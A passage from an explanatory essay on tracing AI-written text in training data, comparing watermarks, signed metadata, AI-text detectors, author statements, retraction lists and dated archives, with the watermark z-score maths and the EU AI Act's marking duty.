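For signed expert text, the loss of rare arguments is a more realistic concern than models producing nonsense. A model could score well on average while becoming less likely to mention an argument that only one economist in 1,000 makes, such as a concern about cyclists. Average error does not measure this loss, but evidence that AI-drafted essays share more of their supporting arguments than human-written ones do makes it plausible.

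Estimates of how much new web text comes from models depend on what is counted. The marketing firm Graphite classified 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl published between 2020 and May 2025. It found that about half of new articles were mostly AI-written by November 2024, and that the share then levelled off. Ahrefs, which sells search tools, checked 900,000 pages that it first found in April 2025 and reported that 74% contained some AI text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Both companies relied on AI detectors, and Common Crawl lacks newspapers that block crawlers. Neither company measured the share of AI text in training data, which may differ because developers discard most web pages.

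### Which marks survive copying

A mark showing that AI drafted a column is useful for training data only if it can still be detected after someone copies the text. The table compares six remedies on that basis.

| Remedy | After copying and pasting | After rewriting or translation | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Survives | Weakens or disappears | That a particular model chose much of the wording |
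| Signed metadata | Usually lost | Lost | Who issued a file, and sometimes how they made it |
| AI-text detector | Still works | Works less well | That the wording resembles a model's |
| Author's attestation | Survives if it is in the text | Survives if the new version keeps it | What the author says they did |
| Retraction feed | Works if the copy can be matched to the paper | Misses paraphrased claims | That a journal has withdrawn a paper |
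| Dated archive | The archive's own copy is unaffected | The archive's own copy is unaffected | That a text existed by a certain date |

### Watermarks and the EU marking duty

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In the method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule uses the previous token to sort the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, and the model slightly favours green. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the rule can count the green tokens. In a text of *T* tokens that a person wrote, about half should be green, and the test statistic for a count of *G* is

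*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

The 800-word bus column has about 1,000 tokens. If 700 are green, *z* is 12.6, which chance could not plausibly produce. If the economist rewrites half of the column, the count falls to about 600 and *z* to 6.3, which is still strong evidence. But a 200-token passage quoted from the rewritten column has a *z* of only 2.8, which about one human passage in 430 would reach by chance. Translating the column normally destroys the pattern because it replaces every word.

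Google put a watermark of a different design, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot. In 2024 it reported a test on nearly 20 million answers in which users rated marked and unmarked text about equally. Watermarks work less well on factual answers, where the model has little choice of words, and people can run open-weight models without one.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched from that date. The extension for older systems ended on 2 December. Text produced before August does not need a mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

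The Act exempts tools from the duty to mark their output if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The economist's column would therefore need no mark if a tool only corrected the finished text, but it would need one if a tool expanded three lines into 800 words. Human review can remove the duty to label text, but not the duty to mark it. An op-ed that an editor has fact-checked could appear without a visible AI label and still contain a hidden mark. A developer with the right tool might then learn something about its origin that the newspaper's readers could not.

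The law requires marks to be reliable and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", which allows considerable leeway for plain text. A mark also can't distinguish a good use of AI from a bad one. The Chilean hydrologist's column, which a model translated from a careful Spanish draft, could carry the same watermark as a column that a model wrote from a one-line request.

### Signatures, detectors and author statements

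Signed metadata is a record attached to a file with a cryptographic signature, which lets anyone check whether the record has been changed. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works best for photographs and video, which people usually share as files. Text is easy to separate from its file, and an extraction program would normally leave the record behind. Some schemes hide a signature in invisible characters between the letters, which remain after pasting but not after a program removes unusual characters. A newspaper's signature would also show only that the newspaper published the column, not who had the ideas in it.

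AI-text detectors suit corpus builders better than editors, because a developer can discard a wrongly flagged text without accusing anyone. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written page in 1,000, a developer who runs it on a billion such pages loses a million, which hardly affects the size of the corpus. The loss matters only if the detector flags some kinds of writers more than others, such as people writing in a second language, because the corpus would then underrepresent them.

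An author's statement such as "I drafted this myself" may survive as long as the text does if it is in the column itself rather than in a box beside it. But it is as easy to fake as a byline. The "Human Authored" mark that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, began offering for books in 2025 relies on authors' own word. A statement about how the work was done is more useful when somebody can check it against drafts or saved conversations, as the Dartmouth committee did with some of Santiago Schnell's statements.

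### Retraction lists and dated archives

Developers can use a separate list of retractions to remove or flag papers in a corpus by matching their identifiers. The Retraction Watch Database had more than 65,000 entries by June 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), and Crossref, which registers identifiers for journal articles, has made the data public since 2023. The Consensus test shows that such data can quickly help a search tool. However, a model that has already trained on a paper cannot check the list unless it looks things up.

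The list also depends on journals to act. It would not have caught the glyphosate review until November 2025, and Study 329 still has only an expression of concern. Glynn (2024) collected published articles with suspected undeclared AI text and found that publishers had corrected an extremely small minority of them. The collection had grown to 768 articles by November 2025. Newspapers have no comparable list, and when the local paper corrects the bus column, nobody notifies the people who have already copied it.

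Dated archives preserve text from before most people could use a chatbot. The programmer John Graham-Cumming compares such text to low-background steel, made before the first nuclear explosions, which scientists later wanted for sensitive radiation detectors. Common Crawl's older snapshots and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine both record when they captured a page. Developers need to rely on that capture date. A developer who accepted the dates that uploaders typed into Zenodo would have mistaken some of Elena Vasquez's 2026 papers for human work from 2020.

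A developer who trained a model only on archives from before 2022 would have no information about later events. Those archives also include articles that their named authors may not have written, such as those DesignWrite prepared for Wyeth and a glyphosate review signed by three toxicologists.
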